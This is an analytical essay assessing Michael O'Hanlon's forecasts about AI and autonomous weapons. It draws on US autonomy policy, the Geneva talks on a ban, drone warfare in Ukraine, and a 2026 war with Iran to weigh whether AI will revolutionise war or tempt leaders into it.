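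The evidence for O'Hanlon's premise about rivals looks mixed. Russia buys American Nvidia processors for its drones on the grey market, which does not suggest that it is about to lead the world in AI. China is a more serious competitor, and even many drones on the Pentagon's approved list contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. But a country can deploy autonomous weapons without leading the world in AI, as the $300 module suggests.

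### Does AI make people more important?

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that AI will increase the need for human judgement. Machines can replace people where a problem is well defined and there is plenty of relevant data. Military problems are usually ambiguous and reliable data is scarce, so people have to decide which data to collect, what to predict and what to do about it. Even junior soldiers may need to understand local politics. An enemy can also change the problem once a machine has learned to solve it.

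This is a good objection to handing over a whole campaign, but it is weaker against O'Hanlon's narrower forecast, because the decisions that allow the least time are often the best defined. An incoming missile is fast, nobody is inside it, and its path is easy to predict. Deciding whether a building is a barracks or a school takes far more judgement, but there is usually time for it. The difficult cases are those that need judgement but allow little time, such as the Tornado over Iraq or a mine that has seconds to distinguish a troop transport from a ferry.

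Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, gives a stronger reason to doubt O'Hanlon's timing. He describes eight barriers to adopting AI in the American military: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. In 2024, for example, a warship captain facing Houthi attacks postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using the system in combat. Steckler also points out that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

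He expects a total war against an equal opponent to lower most of these barriers. O'Hanlon's forecast is about that kind of opponent and extends to 2040, so slow progress in 2026 doesn't refute it. But Steckler warns that an armed force might not have time to adapt after the war starts. It couldn't quickly replace Chinese components or retrain its units, for instance.

### What American policy allows

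The United States does not require a person in the decision-making loop. Its main policy, Directive 3000.09, says that the people in charge of a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. Steckler calls this loose by design, since much depends on what "appropriate" means. The Pentagon has already accepted the argument from speed in the cases where it is most convincing. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts some defences that operators supervise, including ones that protect bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

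The directive was still in force in August 2026, although the Pentagon had to update it by September. Meanwhile, the government has been pushing for faster adoption. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes as the military's twelfth combatant command. An internal memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target date for starting operations is 1 October 2027.

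A military command for drones fits O'Hanlon's expectation that the United States would want more autonomy. But the command could work mostly with drones that people pilot, so its name does not prove that it will use weapons that pick their own targets.

The oversight O'Hanlon asked for has fared worse. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent. In a memorandum of June 2026, the president told the military to deploy new AI models within about a month. The memorandum also called for reliable and controllable systems, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigned no office or money to ensure this.

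### The talks in Geneva

O'Hanlon doesn't explain why a ban would be so hard to verify, but the reason is that autonomy is mostly software. The same drone could wait for approval or attack on its own, depending on a setting. Inspectors cannot see that setting from outside, and the drone's owner could change it after they left.

But verification may matter less than he suggests. In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, banned lasers designed to blind people but set up no inspections. It helped that few armed forces badly wanted such lasers, whereas many do want autonomous weapons.

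The same convention took up autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter that favours a treaty, reports that a clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen countries wanted to finish negotiating within a year. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

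Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines, according to NPR. Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

The supporters of a treaty kept weakening their text to get an agreement. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected those words. By half past three, the draft proposed only to "elaborate" an instrument and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. A group of experts will report in 2028, and the members have left open whether the result will be legally binding.

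Nearly all of this supports O'Hanlon. He predicted Russian opposition in the companion report and American reluctance in the essay, and both were decisive. The best evidence against him is the size of the majority in favour of rules. Those countries could write a treaty without Russia and the United States, as others did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But neither power joined the landmine ban, and Estonia and Latvia withdrew from it in 2025 because they feared Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence what armies consider acceptable, but it would be unlikely to keep such weapons out of a war in the Baltic.

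The United States and China have said more about human control than O'Hanlon's pessimism suggests. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

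The nuclear statement is clear, and both governments have strong reasons to honour it. The agreement that Bessent described is much vaguer, because a commander who launches a swarm and lets it choose the targets is still, in a sense, involved. It also did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

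## Will AI revolutionise war or make victory easier?

A technology can change how armies fight without helping either side win quickly. Machine guns and heavy artillery transformed the Western Front in the First World War, yet the fighting there lasted four years. O'Hanlon thinks AI could help bring about a revolution in military affairs by 2040, but he warns leaders not to expect easy victories from it.

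### O'Hanlon's forecast and his view of Ukraine

In the companion report, O'Hanlon finds no broad revolution between 2000 and 2020 but calls one "entirely possible" in the next two decades. He thinks lasers, hypersonic missiles and new materials could contribute, as well as computers, robotics and AI. China and Russia can also now afford to compete with the West in military innovation, which should speed it up.

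The technology alone would not be enough, because armed forces would have to reorganise around it. O'Hanlon says the period to 2040 may bring a true revolution "or at least" very fast change, a forecast that few outcomes would clearly contradict.

O'Hanlon discussed the wars in Ukraine and Iran in a podcast interview on 26 August 2026, Defense & Aerospace Report's *Brooking's Michael O'Hanlon on Lessons from the Ukraine and Iran Wars* (2026). Five days later, Laird (2026) published an account of the interview in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*. Laird is a defence analyst who treats the interview as support for his own theory about networks of sensors and weapons, so some of the emphasis in the account is probably his rather than O'Hanlon's.

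According to Laird, O'Hanlon said that the war in Ukraine had "revolutionized the close fight", meaning combat near the front line. Mass-produced drones have taken over much of the work of artillery, and hardly anything can move unseen along a 600-mile front. But O'Hanlon thinks this happened largely because the front is static. Each side can cover lines densely with drones when they stay in place for years, but covering every route that a moving army might take is much harder.

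Korea could look similar, since both sides have had decades to fortify a predictable front. O'Hanlon expects a Baltic counterattack to be a war of movement with heavy jamming on both sides, in which NATO might go around the Russian force through its own territory or even Ukraine's. He expects submarines to stay hard to find, and counts them among America's "great aces in the hole".

This is close to his 2018 forecast that robots would change quickly and large vehicles slowly. He remains comfortable with the plan to upgrade the Abrams tank, for example. But AI hardly features in Laird's account, where the revolution comes mostly from cheap drones.

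O'Hanlon's condition about organisation looks harder to meet, at least in the United States. The US Army's acting chief, General Chris LaNeve, decided to turn a new drone battalion into an airborne infantry unit. O'Hanlon doesn't claim to know why, but he worries that new leaders sometimes undo a project because it was their predecessor's. One battalion is weak evidence about a whole army, but units like this one would have to experiment for the Army to reorganise.

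### Is Ukraine a revolution in military affairs?

Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, argues in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that the changes in Ukraine meet the criteria for such a revolution. His test is whether established ways of fighting have stopped producing the results that armies expect. Where drones are dense, a force that gathers for an attack usually takes losses before it reaches the enemy, so Russia has largely switched to assault groups of a few soldiers. Fighter aircraft can control the sky at high altitude but still leave the troops below exposed to drones.

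Zagorodnyuk also describes the organisational change that O'Hanlon considers essential. Ukrainian units repair and modify their own drones, sometimes within days, and a system called Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield. Drone units make up 20 percent of the force but cause more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. By these figures, each person in a drone unit causes on average 16 times as many casualties as each person elsewhere in the force. That exaggerates what drones could do alone, because infantry and mines hold Russian troops where drones can hit them.

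The low price of drones explains much of this. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. If one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 hits. Davis also estimates that a single operator can attack an approaching tank six times before it is close enough to fire back. At the same success rate, one operator has a 47 percent chance of hitting the tank in that time, and three have an 85 percent chance. But the operators have to be in the right place, so a static front suits them well.

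Mandle (2026) rejects the idea of a revolution in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*, an article for the US Army War College. He argues that drones have not changed the outcome of wars, that defences against them are improving, and that they still depend on people. He cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles that mines or missiles have already stopped.

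Although the article is dated August 2026, Mandle looks ahead to peace talks in 2025, so his evidence is much older. Davis cites a report that FPV drones account for half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. In 2026 the Kyiv Independent attributed around 80 percent of all battlefield casualties to small drones. These figures measure different things, but Mandle's estimate of drone damage now looks too low.

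His argument about outcomes also relies on the wrong test. When both sides adopt a weapon, as Russia did by copying Ukraine's drones and building its own, it can change the fighting a great deal without deciding who wins. Mandle is more convincing when he says fully autonomous swarms could count as a revolution, because they would act too fast for human-controlled drones to stop. Zagorodnyuk agrees that such weapons are still immature and says much of the "intelligence" in drone warfare is still human. So even the two writers who disagree most about drones expect most of AI's effect to come later.

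Bronk (2025), an airpower specialist at the British think tank RUSI, takes a position between them in his Foreign Affairs article *America's Drone Delusion*. He accepts that small drones have fundamentally changed infantry combat and cause up to 70 percent of casualties in some parts of the front. But he thinks glide bombs are the main reason Ukraine could not hold key positions in 2024 and 2025. These bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kg, enough to demolish deep fortifications, and Russian aircraft release them from more than 40 miles behind the front.

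Russia dropped more than 60,000 glide bombs in 2025, or about 165 a day, according to a Ukrainian count in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025). Drones may kill most of the soldiers who move while bombs determine who keeps a fortified town, so casualty figures can mislead. Zagorodnyuk counts glide bombs as part of the revolution, which he defines as cheap precision in large quantities. He and Bronk disagree less about what is happening on the battlefield than about whether to call it a "drone revolution".

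They disagree more about how widely the lessons apply. Bronk points out that even the longest-range fibre-optic FPV drones in common use reach only about 15 miles, whereas American forces defending Taiwan would have to come from Guam and other distant bases. China has the world's largest drone industry but still gives priority to crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. Taiwan itself, however, could use huge numbers of small drones against a landing on its beaches.

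### Could drones freeze the front in the Baltic?

O'Hanlon's explanation for the close-fight revolution may partly reverse cause and effect. *Re: Russia* attributes the stalemate to drones, which make it almost impossible to concentrate troops in a strip up to 20 km wide. But the timing supports O'Hanlon on how the stalemate began. Bronk writes that neither side has managed large-scale manoeuvre since mid-2023, after catastrophic losses among their armoured and elite units, and that drones came to dominate the front by 2024.

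Since then, drones have probably helped keep the front where it is. Russia gained an average of 13.24 square kilometres a day in 2025, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 31, 2025* (2025). That equals an average advance of about 14 metres a day along a 600-mile front.

In the imagined war over an Estonian or Latvian village, if sea mines and missiles delayed NATO for weeks, Russian troops would have time to dig in and bring up drones, and NATO might face a static front after all. Zagorodnyuk expects Russia to isolate the battlefield with short-range drones and paralyse NATO's ground forces. NATO could still try to go around the front, as O'Hanlon suggests, and drone teams could not be everywhere. But in the Hedgehog exercise a few Ukrainians with drones embarrassed a much larger force, which suggests that NATO units would first have to learn how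 to move without being seen.

### Would AI tempt leaders into war?

O'Hanlon gives his warning about easy victories in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*. The commentary is undated, but it discusses Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and does not mention the 2026 war with Iran, so he probably wrote it between the two.

O'Hanlon argues that wars often begin when a country thinks it can win quickly, in many cases because it has a new technology before its enemy does. It attacks, the plan fails, and by then the war can't be undone. AI may be especially tempting because it can speed up combat and attacks on command systems. A government might think it could kill or cut off the enemy's leaders before they could respond.

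His historical cases are less uniform than this argument suggests:

| Case | Reason for confidence, according to O'Hanlon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Railways, a strong arms industry and the Schlieffen Plan | Defeat after four years |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941 | Pride in German technology after beating France | Defeat |
| Strategic bombing in the Second World War | A theory that bombing would terrorise people into submission | No quick submission |
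| Korea, 1950 | No particular technology | A long war |
| The United States in Vietnam | Helicopters and bombing | Failure |
| The United States in Iraq, 2003 | Precision weapons | A quick overthrow, then a long war |
| Russia in Ukraine, 2022 | The easy seizure of Crimea in 2014 | A long war |

Only four of the seven examples closely fit the claim that a new technology tempted a government into war. O'Hanlon names no technology for Korea or for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the bombing theorists argued about how to win a war rather than whether to start one.

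O'Hanlon also seems to have chosen his cases because they went badly. He concedes that rapid victories sometimes happen, and mentions Germany's defeat of France, the seizure of Crimea and the fall of Saddam Hussein. He could have added Prussia, which beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866 with infantry carrying breech-loading rifles, or Azerbaijan, which used drones to help defeat Armenian forces in 44 days in 2020. The Gulf War of 1991, which started the debate that made him a forecaster, was also won quickly with new weapons.

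O'Hanlon's list shows that governments can be disastrously wrong when they are confident that a new weapon will bring a quick victory. That is nearly enough to support his conclusion that an advantage in AI would not make rapid victory "predictable". The list cannot show that most such plans fail, because it doesn't cover every war that a government started with this expectation, including the successes.

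There is also a theoretical reason to agree with him. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that even a perfect intelligence would often lose, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard. However clever the attacker is, it will choose the guarded road half the time. AI could still help the attacker find out which road the defender had picked, for example by breaking into its communications, so unpredictability only protects a side that can keep its plans secret.

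The quick successes that O'Hanlon concedes also suggest a narrower danger than a failed conquest, namely a limited land grab. Russia took Crimea before anyone could organise a response, and O'Hanlon's Baltic scenario follows a similar plan. Zagorodnyuk thinks that drones currently favour the defender. If so, they make it harder to conquer a whole country but easier to keep a small piece of territory after seizing it. A leader planning such a seizure might correctly expect an easy first week but wrongly assume that the other side would accept the result.

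Leaders may also use AI when deciding whether to fight, which Erskine and Miller (2026) examine in *Computer says, "war"*. O'Hanlon's warning is about what leaders believe about AI, so it would apply even if they never got advice from AI.

### Did AI help the United States win in Iran?

The 2026 war with Iran tested the idea that strikes on an enemy's leaders can bring a quick victory. The United States and Israel had far stronger forces, and AI helped American planners find and rank targets. Boot (2026) notes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* that their strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other leaders.

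Iran kept fighting despite more than 13,000 American strikes. Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in the 39 days before the fighting stopped on 8 April. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, hit several radars and killed seven American service members. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in place and the United States had not achieved its objectives.

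According to Laird, O'Hanlon said in August that Iran had used Russian-assisted surveillance to strike America's Gulf partners precisely. American forces were once almost the only ones that could see and hit distant targets so well. A weaker country can now borrow or buy some of that ability, which makes it harder to win before the enemy can hit back.

This is strong evidence that killing a country's leaders need not end a war, even for a side with AI and control of the air, though a government that depended more on one person might have collapsed. It is weaker evidence on whether AI makes wars more likely, since none of these accounts shows that Washington attacked because it was confident in AI. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees another failure of strategic air power, and that may be the better explanation. The United States did not invade, and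 bombing alone had often failed to bring down governments long before anyone used AI to choose targets.

The war has not clearly ended since Scharre wrote. In late July, the School of War podcast's *The dangerous pause in Iran* (2026) still described the fighting as paused. By 21 August, President Trump had declared the Strait of Hormuz American territory and threatened Iran with an economic "D-Day", according to Defense & Aerospace Report's *Washington Roundtable* (2026). American forces were still destroying Iranian minelaying boats in early December, almost eight months after the 39-day campaign stopped.
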